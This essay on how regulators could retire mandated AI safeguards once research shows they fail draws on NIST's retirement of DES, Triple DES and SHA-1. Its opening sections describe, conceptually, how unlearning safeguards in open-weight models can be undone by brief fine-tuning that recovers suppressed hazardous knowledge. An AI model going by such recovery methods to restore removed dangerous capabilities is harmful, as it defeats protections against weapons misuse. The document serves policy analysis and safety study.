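# Retiring mandated AI safety techniques once research shows they fail

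## Rules that name a safety technique, and what it means for one to fail

A technique mandate is a rule that requires a named method, or accepts that method as compliance, instead of requiring a result. Such rules are practical because an inspector can check whether a company used a method much more easily than whether its product is safe. But each rule reflects only what was known when it was drafted. If researchers later find that the method does not work, the rule can remain in force, and a company that follows it will have proof of compliance but little protection.

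Once a regulator names an AI safeguard in a rule, it has to decide what happens to the rule if research shows the safeguard fails. Cryptography, the protection of information by mathematical algorithms, has dealt with the same problem for fifty years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves algorithms by name, reviews them, and retires them on published dates.

### An invented case: unlearning as a condition of release

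Suppose a regulator worries that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. It requires developers to apply Method X, an unlearning method that did well in the tests of the day, before publishing a model's weights. A developer applies Method X, asks the model the regulator's test questions, gets wrong answers or refusals, and publishes the weights. Eight months later, a university group reports that the model answers most of the questions again after brief fine-tuning. The rule still names Method X, so the next developer who applies it still complies. Copies of the first model are already on thousands of hard disks.

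The case is invented, but researchers have reported results of this kind for several real unlearning methods.

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They hold whatever knowledge the model has. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen requests, block a user or switch the model off. Nobody can do this for a copy on someone else's machine, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to be in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. It costs far less than the original training, and people mostly use it for ordinary purposes, such as fitting a model to a firm's own documents, but it can also weaken or undo a safeguard. Tamper resistance is how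 much of this kind of alteration a safeguard can withstand.

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training has to retrain the model or accept the gap. Unlearning costs less and works on models that already exist, which makes it more tempting for a regulator to name.

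Whether Method X has failed depends on whether it removed the knowledge from the model or only suppressed it. A model with suppressed knowledge stops showing it, but the knowledge is still in the weights and someone can bring it back. If the knowledge is no longer in the weights, restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Either kind of model may fail the regulator's questions, so the only way to tell them apart is to try to recover the knowledge. The result is a measure of effort, such as the number of examples or hours of computing needed, rather than a simple pass or fail. A regulator who wants to say that a method has failed must therefore also specify how little recovery effort counts as failure.

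### Two goals under one word

Another difficulty with a rule that names unlearning is that researchers use the word for two different goals. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the term to Cao and Yang, who coined it in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data. Most early work responded to privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to be forgotten, so a company that has trained a model on someone's data needs a way to remove that data from the model. Later papers also used the word for removing toxic language, copyrighted books, and knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular data "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the later goal.

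The privacy goal has an exact definition. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set (the examples that have to go) and $A$ the training procedure. The ideal result is $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained from scratch on everything except $S$. Retraining is expensive, so an unlearning algorithm $U$ starts from the finished model $A(D)$ and tries to reach the same place for less. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each procedure yields a spread of possible models, and the definition compares the two spreads. For every set $R$ of possible models it requires

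$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearned models are statistically identical to the retrained ones. Larger values allow a looser match.

The established definition of untraining doesn't require the model to lose the knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. A model retrained without those three shapes gets the star wrong, because fewer other stars remain to learn from, but still gets the two circles right, because the data set contains plenty of others. A perfect untraining algorithm has to reproduce both results. If the circles are documents about a pathogen, a developer could untrain a thousand of them perfectly and still release a model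 that had learnt the same facts from documents outside the forget set. This would satisfy the established definition and, on one reasonable reading of the word, comply with the rule.

Removing dangerous knowledge therefore needs a stricter standard. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition in which $S^{\text{full}}$ is all the training examples that capture a behaviour or concept, and $S$ is a representative subset. An unlearning algorithm succeeds if the model it produces is indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, a model trained without any examples in $S^{\text{full}}$. They concede that specifying $S^{\text{full}}$ may be impossible in practice, and they leave open how to measure "indistinguishable", so no inspector could apply the definition directly.

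Researchers can test indirectly whether a method removed knowledge from a model by comparing how much fine-tuning it needs to relearn that knowledge with how much a model retrained without the material needs. If the first model needs much less, the method at least partly suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it. The comparison model must really have lacked the material, because even such a model may learn a topic quickly from what it knows of related ones. Recovering the knowledge this quickly shows that the method failed, but an unsuccessful attempt shows only that these researchers could not recover it with the budget they had.

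Cryptographers have long worked with the same asymmetry. They trust most ciphers because capable people have tried and failed to break them, and a single paper can end that trust.

### From statute to product

Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, write that one purpose of NIST's guidance is to plan for changes that new attacks or more powerful computers make necessary. NIST's arrangements have several layers, and a retirement usually affects only the lower ones.

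The top layer is law, which works without Congress having to choose a cipher. Barker and Roginsky cite the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes NIST responsible for developing information security standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements for federal information systems. These do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly agree. The Secretary of Commerce has statutory authority to make standards mandatory for federal agencies.

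A Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) is a formal standard that the Secretary can make binding. FIPS 197, for example, specifies the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. A Special Publication (SP) is a NIST guideline or recommendation, and those on information security are numbered in the 800 series. NIST can change a Special Publication less formally than a FIPS. To revise or withdraw a FIPS, it must publish notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. For a Special Publication, it posts drafts and announcements itself. Both kinds are voluntary outside the federal government, although NIST's *Background and Approach* notes that many sectors rely on them.

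NIST Special Publication 800-131A lists the algorithms in the standards and gives each a status. A companion guide to FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, can allow other algorithms that are not in any FIPS or NIST recommendation.

A change to a written standard reaches manufacturers through a validation programme that checks their products. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts or signs data. According to the summary in NIST's *Search Publications*, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) validates third-party assertions that such modules meet the requirements of FIPS 140-3. In November 2026 NIST (2026) announced a revision of its guidelines on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Under the plan, the CMVP will set a timeline after which a module needs a strong justification to include TLS 1.2, and an exceptional one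 to include the older 1.0 or 1.1 in non-governmental servers.

The regulator in the invented case had only one layer, a rule that named "Method X". The only way to retire the method was to amend the rule, with whatever hearings and votes that required. If the rule had said "a method on the current list", someone would still have had to maintain the list, but they could have updated it after a bad result without amending the rule.

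### Four statuses

In the October 2024 draft of the third revision of SP 800-131A, Barker and Roginsky define four statuses for algorithms.

| Status | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use of the algorithm and key length, in accordance with any associated guidance |
| Deprecated | Use, but with some security risk, which the data owner must examine before deciding whether to go on |
| Disallowed | No further use for the stated purpose |
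| Legacy use | Only the processing of information that already has the protection, such as decrypting old files or verifying old signatures |

NIST also calls an acceptable algorithm "approved". The status often depends on key length, certain parameters, or how someone uses the algorithm, so one algorithm can have several statuses. For example, AES is acceptable, but the draft proposes to retire one way of using it for confidentiality, the ECB mode. That mode encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and patterns in the original remain visible.

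When NIST deprecates an algorithm, it acknowledges a known weakness and leaves the owner of the data to judge whether the risk is tolerable for that data and purpose. A hospital whose records must stay private for decades may decide differently from a firm whose messages lose all value by the evening. Deprecation also gives users time to move to another algorithm.

Legacy use allows an agency to open archived files encrypted under an old cipher. A flat ban would lock the agency out of its own records. Barker and Roginsky warn, however, that software should by default treat data processed this way as having no more assurance of integrity or confidentiality than unprotected data, and that the user interface should make the difference clear. They add that limiting decryption does little for confidentiality. If the old encryption is weak, an attacker with a copy of the file can read it whether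 or not the owner opens it again.

The draft also proposes retiring a family of hash functions (algorithms that reduce a file to a short fingerprint) with 224-bit output on 31 December 2030. Barker and Roginsky ask reviewers whether that date would place an unacceptable burden on implementers or users, so NIST is openly considering that burden, along with the strength of the attack, in setting the timetable.

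These definitions are still draft wording. NIST published the draft on 21 October 2024 and took comments until 4 December, but no final version seems to have followed in the two years since, a long time for a document meant to keep statuses current. In April 2026 the document history for Barker and Roginsky's third revision contained only the draft. NIST's *News & Updates* for late June to late October 2026 include no announcement of a final text, and the newest entries in NIST's publication search in mid-November don't include one either. The latest final version is Revision 2, which Barker and Roginsky (2019) published under the same title in March 2019. At least two of the terms, "deprecated" and "disallowed", appear settled. In October 2026 NIST published its final report on replacing algorithms that a quantum computer could break, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by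 Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026). Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains both terms in that report in the same sense as the draft.

### The Crypto Publication Review Board

NIST's Crypto Publication Review Board, part of the institute's Computer Security Division, is responsible for noticing when a cryptographic standard has become outdated. According to NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project*, the board chooses publications for review based on their date and any issues that have come up since they appeared. It aims to review each one at least every five years, and sooner if problems arise. The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 was already subject to review every five years.

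NIST describes the procedure in five steps. First, the Board opens a public comment period on a publication. Second, NIST reviews the publication internally and considers the comments. Third, the Board announces a proposed decision with a summary of the internal analysis, and opens a second comment period. Fourth, NIST considers the new comments and decides whether to go ahead. Fifth, it announces the decision and carries it out. Outsiders can therefore object twice, the second time knowing what NIST plans to do and why.

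NIST's *Publication Decision Options* lists five possible outcomes for a publication. Reaffirming it confirms that it is current and leaves it unchanged. Updating it corrects errors or clarifies the wording without changing the technical content. Revising it makes significant changes, possibly technical ones, and requires at least one more round of public comment. Converting it means withdrawing it and moving some of its content elsewhere, such as into another standard. Ordinary withdrawal is phased, with advance notice and a set date. NIST keeps withdrawn texts online for historical purposes, under a new cover page that states their status.

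SP 800-102, a 2009 recommendation on using timestamps to establish when someone made a digital signature, went through every step. The Board called for comments on 15 November 2024 and closed the period on 14 January 2025. On 10 April it proposed withdrawal because outside standards bodies had since developed more relevant and comprehensive guidance (NIST, 2025). The second comment period ended on 12 May and drew one comment, which supported withdrawal. NIST announced the withdrawal on 1 July, seven and a half months after the first call (NIST, 2025). SP 800-102 had become redundant and its users had other guidance to follow, but nobody had broken anything in it.

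NIST revises its cryptographic publications more often than it withdraws them. *Completed Reviews* lists 22 publications reviewed up to January 2026, counting a supplement with its parent document. NIST decided to revise 11 of them and withdrew six. It updated three, converted one, and reaffirmed one without change.

The same record shows that some reviews started well after the five-year goal. SP 800-102 was fifteen years old when its review began. AES dates from November 2001, and the review on record opened in May 2021. Some of the delay is backlog, since the earliest reviews in the record began only that month, but the form of the commitment also contributes. A five-year goal is a weak kind of review clause, a provision that someone re-examine a rule at set times, so a publication stays in force if the Board is late. Under a sunset clause, it would lapse on a set date unless someone renewed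 it.

Reviews also vary widely in length. In 2021, NIST withdrew three old publications on public-key infrastructure four months after the first call for comments. The review of SP 800-38D, which covers a widely used mode of AES, took two years and seven months. When a review ends in a decision to revise, the revision itself takes more time. The Board called for comments on SP 800-38E, which covers encryption of storage devices, in August 2021, and proposed only an update in February 2023. A year later, after the second comment period, NIST decided on a revision instead, and the draft appeared in September 2026, five years after the first call. These reviews show how long an ordinary question can take in a body with permanent staff and a settled procedure. None of them responded to an emergency, so they are little evidence of how fast NIST can move when it must.

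NIST can shorten the procedure. It asked for comments on the TLS guidelines in May 2026 and decided in November to revise them without a second comment period, because the comments agreed with what it already planned. It also reserves the power to withdraw a publication immediately, without the formal review, for example if someone discovers technical errors that are detrimental to stakeholders. NIST needs the public to trust that it will use this power honestly, and it adopted much of its present openness in reforms that followed the withdrawal of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it had approved.

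## The Data Encryption Standard, 1977 to 2007

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the first encryption algorithm the US government published and endorsed to protect unclassified data. Federal agencies had to use it, banks adopted it for cash machines and transfers, and it became the most widely used cipher in the world. The Secretary of Commerce withdrew it in May 2005, almost thirty years after two cryptographers described the attack that made it obsolete.

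*The Data Encryption Standard*, a 1988 paper by Smid and Branstad, gives an insiders' account of the standard's origins. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called, invited submissions in 1973 and again in 1974. IBM submitted an algorithm in response to the second call, and NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, to evaluate it. NBS issued the standard on 15 January 1977.

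DES encrypts data in 64-bit blocks. Each block goes through sixteen rounds of substitution and rearrangement controlled by a 56-bit key, and the same key decrypts it. The algorithm is public and only the key is secret, so anyone who intercepts a message can try one key after another until readable text comes out. Designers can't prevent this attack, called exhaustive search, but they can try to leave attackers no quicker method and provide so many keys that the search is infeasible.

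### A ceiling of 56 bits

A 56-bit key can take $2^{56}$ values, or about $7.2 \times 10^{16}$. On average an attacker finds the right one halfway through, so a machine that tests $r$ keys a second needs

$$T = \frac{2^{56}}{2r}$$

seconds. At a trillion keys a second, $T$ is about 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. At 88 billion keys a second it is about 409,000 seconds, or 4.7 days. Users can't improve these figures by handling DES more carefully, because the number of keys is part of the algorithm. Meanwhile $r$ rises, for the same money, with every generation of chips.

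On 22 October 1975, while DES was still a proposal, Martin Hellman wrote in a letter that he and Whitfield Diffie thought it probably secure against commercial attackers but possibly very vulnerable to an intelligence agency. He described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, for a total of a trillion keys a second, and estimated its cost at $20 million. Diffie and Hellman (1977) published the case in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* in June 1977, five months after NBS issued the standard. According to Smid and Branstad, Diffie and Hellman argued that adding eight bits to the key would put the search beyond even an intelligence agency's budget, and that removing eight would expose DES to almost any organisation of reasonable size. Eight bits change the number of keys by a factor of 256, so searching every key on Hellman's machine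 would take seven months with a 64-bit key, 20 hours with a 56-bit key and less than five minutes with a 48-bit key.

NBS held two workshops on the criticisms in 1976, and for one of them it asked participants to design a large machine to recover DES keys. Prospective users and vendors agreed that the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but considered 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years. Some also worried that a longer key would make products impossible to export. NBS kept the 56-bit key and answered the critics in part by providing for a review of it every five years.

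According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the algorithm, the critics still objected that encrypted data would stay sensitive for more than five years and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used. Some also suspected NSA of hiding a trap door in the algorithm's substitution tables. Nobody found one, and NIST concludes the late changes to the tables made DES stronger. The critics were right about the key, though.

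### Three reaffirmations

NBS completed the first review in 1983 and reaffirmed DES.

For the second review, in March 1987, NBS asked the public whether to reaffirm DES for five years, withdraw it, or restrict it to certain uses such as electronic funds transfers. It ruled out technical changes to the algorithm in advance, so nobody could use the review to propose a longer key. Of the 33 comments it received, 12 came from federal agencies and 31 supported reaffirmation. Many commenters pointed out that no adequate alternative existed and that withdrawal would leave organisations without protection. The Secretary of Commerce reaffirmed the standard, and NBS reissued it in January 1988 with minor editorial changes.

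NSA had started a programme in 1984 to replace DES with its own algorithms, partly because DES had become an attractive target. It intended to keep the new algorithms secret and to supply them only in sealed chips from approved manufacturers. Smid and Branstad list the drawbacks: there could be no software versions, competition would be restricted, and compatible equipment would probably not be available abroad. NBS agreed to consider waivers for agencies that wanted to use these devices instead of DES, but it did not make them the standard.

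The third review opened in September 1992, fifteen years after DES took effect, when its expected life was just ending. NIST reaffirmed the standard in 1993, noting in *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* that the algorithm would be more than twenty years old at the next review, in 1998. NIST said it would consider stronger alternatives then and might propose one as a replacement. In the meantime, it made DES easier to adopt by allowing software implementations as well as hardware ones.

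NIST later explained its thinking in *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999). It had known of the concern about the key's length in 1993, but believed that 56 bits would be enough for the expected life of the standard. Users who needed more security could apply DES three times with different keys, a method called Triple DES.

DES already had little security margin. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. That implies almost three trillion keys a second, nearly three times the speed of Hellman's machine at a twentieth of the price. Wiener used only mature technology so that nobody could dismiss the design as a guess about future chips. In a bulletin the following February, NIST (1995) still judged DES adequate for its intended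 unclassified uses and repeated that it would look at alternatives in 1998.

### The search of July 1998

Until 1997 the argument that the DES key was too short rested on designs and estimates. That year a well-publicised competition challenged anyone to read a DES-encrypted message, and teams with tens of thousands of computers found the key after about five months. NIST then advised agencies that DES, properly used, was still secure enough for many applications (NIST 1999). This advice was defensible, because an attack that needs tens of thousands of volunteers can't be kept secret and so is no use to a spy.

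The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation, then built a machine that one attacker could have run in private. It consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to 27 boards, each with 64 custom chips. According to EFF, the machine took less than a year to build, cost less than $250,000 and tested more than 88 billion keys a second. It took 56 hours to find the key to a new challenge message set by RSA Laboratories. Rambus's account of the project dates the discovery to 15 July 1998 and gives a speed of 92 billion keys a second.

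EFF was lucky to find the key in 56 hours. At 88 billion keys a second, its machine had covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. EFF was campaigning against the government's encryption policy and wanted to disprove official claims that breaking DES would take networks costing many millions of dollars, but outsiders could check its result. RSA Laboratories had chosen the message, and EFF published the complete design of the chips, boards and software so that others could reproduce the work.

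The machine was slower than the ones Hellman and Wiener had described on paper, and few specialists learnt anything new about DES itself. In EFF's announcement, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier said that experts had known for years that such a machine was possible, and that the news was how cheaply someone could build it.

By then DES was in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products, according to a December 1997 count that EFF cited. Diffie (1998) predicted in the foreword to EFF's book that even the most convincing proof of insecurity would not outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment. He thought people would go on using it and persuade themselves that it met their needs.

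NIST's first response was mild. In its September 1998 bulletin, *Cryptography Standards and Infrastructures for the Twenty-First Century*, NIST accepted that a single determined attacker could apparently build an effective machine for attacking DES. It added that the attack might pose no immediate threat in some cases, and suggested that organisations consider moving to Triple DES depending on their risks.

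### Triple DES takes over

The scheduled review led to a third revision of the standard, FIPS 46-3. NIST published a draft in January 1999 and received four comments, all in favour of revising. The Secretary approved the final version in October, and it took effect on 25 March 2000, twenty months after EFF's search.

In FIPS 46-3, NIST wrote that it could no longer support ordinary "single" DES for many applications, and allowed it only in legacy systems. This was looser than today's "legacy use" status, because an old system could still encrypt new data. NIST encouraged agencies with such systems to move to Triple DES, but set no deadline.

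Triple DES, which NIST now called the approved encryption algorithm "of choice", runs each block $P$ through DES three times:

$$C = E_{K_3}\big(D_{K_2}(E_{K_1}(P))\big)$$

Here $E$ is DES encryption, $D$ is DES decryption, and $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ are keys of 56 bits each. Users can also set $K_3$ equal to $K_1$ so that they need only two keys. NIST put the effective key length at 112 bits with two keys and 168 with three. Even with 112 bits, an exhaustive search takes $2^{56}$ times as long as one against DES.

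The middle step made the transition easier. If all three keys are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption and the result is ordinary DES. A Triple DES product could therefore exchange data with an old DES system and switch to full strength when the other side was ready. NIST told agencies buying equipment to support a legacy system that they should, where feasible, buy Triple DES products and run them this way. The new purchases would then not prolong the use of DES.

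FIPS 46-3 also allowed the head of an agency to waive the standard if compliance would harm the mission of a federal computer system's operator, or if it would impose a major cost on the operator that savings elsewhere in government did not offset. The agency head could delegate this power only to a designated senior official. Each waiver required a written decision with reasons. The agency had to send a copy to NIST, notify a committee in each house of Congress, and publish a notice in the Federal Register.

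### The wait for a successor

NIST had started work on a permanent replacement before EFF's machine ran. In April 1997 it held a workshop on requirements for what became AES, and in September it called for candidates, with a deadline of 15 June 1998, one month before the key search. NIST received 21 submissions, and 15 met its requirements. It invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them, and cut the field to five in August 1999. The Secretary approved AES in November 2001, the year NIST had planned to finish. AES offers keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and runs faster than Triple DES on most equipment.

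DES lasted as long as it did in large part because AES was not ready. At each review NIST asked whether DES was still adequate, which in practice meant adequate compared with what agencies would otherwise use. In 1987 most of them would have had a secret NSA algorithm or no encryption. Smid and Branstad argued that an attacker could get into most systems for much less than the tens of millions of dollars that breaking DES would then have cost, and that it made no sense to leave data unprotected while waiting for something better. NIST was also right about the design, since after a quarter of a century of cryptanalysis, exhaustive search was still the practical way to break DES.

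This defence is weaker for the 1990s. The developers of DES had known since the 1970s that they could run it three times to lengthen the key, although NBS did not stress this in public. NIST could have urged agencies in 1993 to use Triple DES, at least for information that needed long-term protection, but it did not tell them they could use it until 1997. However, the banking industry's specification of Triple DES was still a draft in September 1998, so NIST had no finished specification to mandate in 1993.

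The reviews also took too little account of how long secrets have to last. NIST judged whether DES could resist attack during the life of the standard, but data often has to stay secret for longer than that. Suppose an agency encrypted a ten-year plan in 1994, under the newly reaffirmed standard, and an eavesdropper copied it. Four years later, anyone with $250,000 could have decrypted the copy, with six years of the plan still to run. The critics had raised this objection in the 1970s, and reviewing the standard every five years did not address it.

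After AES arrived in 2001, DES remained approved for legacy systems for another two years and eight months before NIST proposed to withdraw it, at the end of the next scheduled review. The lack of a successor does not explain this delay. NIST had stated in FIPS 46-3 that it would re-evaluate DES, whatever the schedule, if there was a breakthrough in technology or a mathematical weakness, but it did not use this provision when AES arrived.

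### Withdrawal

| Date | Step | What agencies could still do with single DES |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2004 | NIST proposes withdrawal and asks for comments by 9 September | Use it in legacy systems, as under FIPS 46-3 |
| 9 February 2005 | NIST stops validating new DES implementations, except those already under contract for testing | Use validated products |
| 19 May 2005 | The withdrawal takes effect and a two-year transition begins | Use validated products, at their own risk |
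| 19 May 2007 | NIST removes DES from its list of approved security functions | Nothing, apart from one use within the Digital Signature Standard; DES survives as a component of Triple DES |

NIST proposed withdrawing DES in *Announcing Proposed Withdrawal of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS)* (2004) because it was now vulnerable to exhaustive search by massive parallel computation and no longer strong enough to protect government information. NIST also proposed withdrawing two companion standards, one on implementing DES and one on its modes of operation, because they would have no purpose without it.

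Fifteen organisations and individuals commented, thirteen of them from the private sector. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2005), seven supported withdrawal. Another five accepted that DES was inadequate but raised questions about the transition or asked NIST to keep the specification available. One industry organisation and two individuals opposed withdrawal because they and others had invested heavily in DES, much as Diffie had predicted.

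NIST rejected the objections about investments in DES. It replied that DES no longer protected federal information adequately and that it had told agencies in 1999 to start moving away from it. But it agreed to keep the withdrawn standards online, marked as inadequate for federal information, because DES was also used by groups outside NIST's authority, such as broadcasters protecting digital television.

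Another commenter wanted agencies to be able to keep decryption-only products so they could read their old files. NIST referred to its draft key management guidance, which recommended re-encrypting such files with an approved algorithm.

NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) set out the details of the two-year transition. The validation programme added a caveat to the DES entry of every listed product: "transitional phase only – valid until May 19, 2007". Agencies could keep using these products but had to accept the security risks, and NIST strongly recommended against it. NIST considered DES unfit for any data that had to stay confidential for more than a very short time. The arrangement closely resembles the status NIST now calls deprecated, with a fixed end date. The plan contains no waiver procedure.

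On the final date, products that offered DES alongside AES or Triple DES kept their validation, and NIST moved DES to their lists of non-approved functions. Products whose only approved function was DES no longer met the standard for cryptographic modules, and federal agencies could not use them. NIST kept the list of DES validations as a historical record.

The formal retirement took two years and ten months from proposal to final date. NIST stopped validating new DES products more than three months before it withdrew the standard, so fewer agencies would have new DES equipment to replace by 2007. The longer delay was before the proposal, which came six years after EFF's search. Approved use ended nearly nine years after the search.

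### The retirement of Triple DES

NIST had always meant Triple DES to give way to AES eventually, but it expected the two to coexist for a long time. NIST's history cites a 1999 estimate that a 112-bit key should be secure until about 2050. In 2005 NIST still considered three-key Triple DES adequate for many years to come. To encourage the use of AES, NIST published it as a FIPS but published Triple DES only as a Special Publication, SP 800-67.

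Triple DES had inherited another limit from DES. Its key is longer, but it still encrypts 64 bits at a time. If a user encrypts enough data under one set of keys, some encrypted blocks will repeat by chance, which reveals information about the data. One commenter on the 2004 proposal had made a related suggestion, that users of two-key Triple DES change keys before they reached $2^{40}$ blocks, or about nine terabytes. NIST replied that this was outside the scope of the withdrawal. By 2019, SP 800-67 allowed no more than $2^{20}$ blocks for each set of three keys, or about eight megabytes, which is smaller than many files.

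In the March 2019 revision of SP 800-131A, Barker and Roginsky disallowed encryption with two-key Triple DES and immediately deprecated encryption with the three-key version. Existing applications could continue using three-key encryption until 31 December 2023, but new ones could not adopt it. After that date it was disallowed unless other NIST guidance specifically permitted it. Decryption with both versions remained allowed as legacy use.

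The second retirement, of Triple DES, was easier to schedule. AES had been a federal standard for more than seventeen years when the 2019 revision appeared, and Triple DES users had almost five more years to switch to AES. NIST could also set the date in a Special Publication, without asking the Secretary of Commerce to withdraw a standard.

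## SHA-1, retired one use at a time

NIST could retire DES as a whole because DES had essentially one use, encryption, and its short key made it unfit for that. SHA-1 has many uses, and the attacks on it weakened some far more than others. In 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop signing documents with it but let them keep using it for other purposes. The last approved uses end on 31 December 2030, 25 years after researchers announced the first serious attack.

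SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string called a hash, in this case 160 bits long. Even a slight change to the message alters the hash drastically. Anyone can compute the hash of a message, but the hash can't be used to reconstruct the message. NIST standardised SHA-1 in 1995 as a slightly modified version of a hash function from 1993.

### What a collision breaks

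SHA-1 has only $2^{160}$ possible hashes, and there are far more possible messages, so some messages must share a hash. Two messages with the same hash are called a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision in practice.

An attacker can always look for a collision by hashing messages at random. If the hash has $n$ bits, then $q$ messages form about $q^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of collisions is

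$$\frac{q^2}{2}\cdot 2^{-n} = \frac{q^2}{2^{n+1}}$$

which reaches one half at $q = 2^{n/2}$. For SHA-1 that means $2^{80}$ hashes, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. It is much harder to find a second message that matches one particular document. Only pairs that include that document count, so the search takes about $2^{160}$ attempts.

Collisions matter for digital signatures because the signer applies a secret key to a document's hash instead of the document itself. Suppose a supplier prepares two contracts with the same hash, one for $10,000 and one for $10 million. If the customer signs the first, the signature is also valid for the second, even though nobody stole the customer's key. This works only because the supplier wrote both contracts. If someone else had written the first, the supplier would have had to create a second contract that matched its hash, which is the harder problem.

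Some other uses of hash functions don't depend on collision resistance. A hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) lets two parties who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message between them. HMAC hashes the key along with the message, so an outsider can't compute hashes in advance and look for a match. Key derivation functions, which make several keys from one secret, and random number generators don't depend on collision resistance either.

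Replying to Goldman (2026) in the mailing list thread *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, Martin Bonner suggested as a rule of thumb that new protocols should use a collision-resistant hash in case that property turns out to matter, but that careful analysis may show an existing protocol is still secure. NIST made roughly the same distinction for sixteen years.

### The attack of 2005 and the deadline of 2010

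In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method of finding SHA-1 collisions in about $2^{69}$ operations, 2,048 times fewer than a random search needs. They had not produced a collision. A machine that computed SHA-1 hashes as fast as EFF's machine tested DES keys would still have taken about 210 years, compared with about 435,000 for a random search. But an intelligence agency with a few hundred such machines could have finished within a year.

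In March 2006, NIST acted on the theoretical result by telling federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 "as soon as practical" for digital signatures, time stamps and anything else that needs collision resistance. After 2010, agencies had to use the SHA-2 family of hash functions for these purposes and could keep SHA-1 only for HMACs, key derivation and random number generators. NIST encouraged designers to choose SHA-2 for everything new, even for these remaining uses.

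Unlike the critics of DES in the 1970s, NIST already had a successor to offer. It had published three SHA-2 functions in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002) in August 2002, more than two years before the attack. The functions came out of routine maintenance of the standard. The 1995 version called for a review within five years, according to *Announcing Draft Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) 180–2, Secure Hash Standard* (2001), and NIST published a draft replacement in May 2001. After the attack, NIST also began a competition for another hash function, which produced SHA-3 in 2015.

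NIST also tried a repair, publishing a recommendation on randomised hashing in February 2009. The signer mixes random data into a message before hashing it, so that two documents prepared in advance to share a hash no longer do. NIST withdrew the recommendation on 15 December 2022, the day it announced the end of SHA-1.

### The deadline slips

NIST did not keep to the 2010 deadline. NIST (2015) dates the first edition of SP 800-131A, its list of algorithms and their statuses, to 13 January 2011, less than two weeks after the deadline passed. That edition only deprecated new SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013, and disallowed them from 2014. An agency that had done nothing since 2006 could therefore keep creating SHA-1 signatures for three more years if it accepted the risk.

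The new date coincided with a general increase in required strength. Barker and Roginsky explain in their 2019 revision that agencies needed at least 80 bits of security strength to protect data before 2014 and have needed at least 112 since then. A signature is no stronger than the weaker of its signature algorithm and the collision resistance of its hash. SHA-1 produces a 160-bit hash, which provides at most 80 bits of collision resistance even if it has no known flaws. SHA-1 signatures would therefore have failed the new requirement in 2014 even if the 2005 attack had never happened. The attack led NIST to urge agencies to move early, but agencies that ignored the advice had the same deadline they would have had without the attack.

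NIST also softened its wording. In 2006 it wrote that agencies "must" use SHA-2 for signatures after 2010. In September 2012, and again in identical terms in August 2015, it wrote that they "should" stop generating signatures with SHA-1, and referred them to SP 800-131A for further guidance. The two later statements also allowed agencies to verify old signatures and time stamps. The 2006 list of permitted uses had left this out, so read literally, it would have prevented an agency from checking the signature on a contract from 2004.

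NIST also had to adjust the mandate for the successor. FIPS 180-4, the current version of the hash standard, required agencies to use only the hash functions it specified, and NIST was about to specify SHA-3 in a separate document, FIPS 202. In May 2014 NIST proposed amending the clause to allow functions from either standard, and it completed the change in August 2015, when it published SHA-3. Without the amendment, the clause, which was written to keep out weak hash functions, would have barred agencies from using SHA-3. Because NIST amended it and published SHA-3 together, agencies faced no delay.

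### Collisions in practice

On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, released the first public SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash. Finding it took about $2^{63}$ SHA-1 computations, which they estimated would take 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. They spread the work over many machines.

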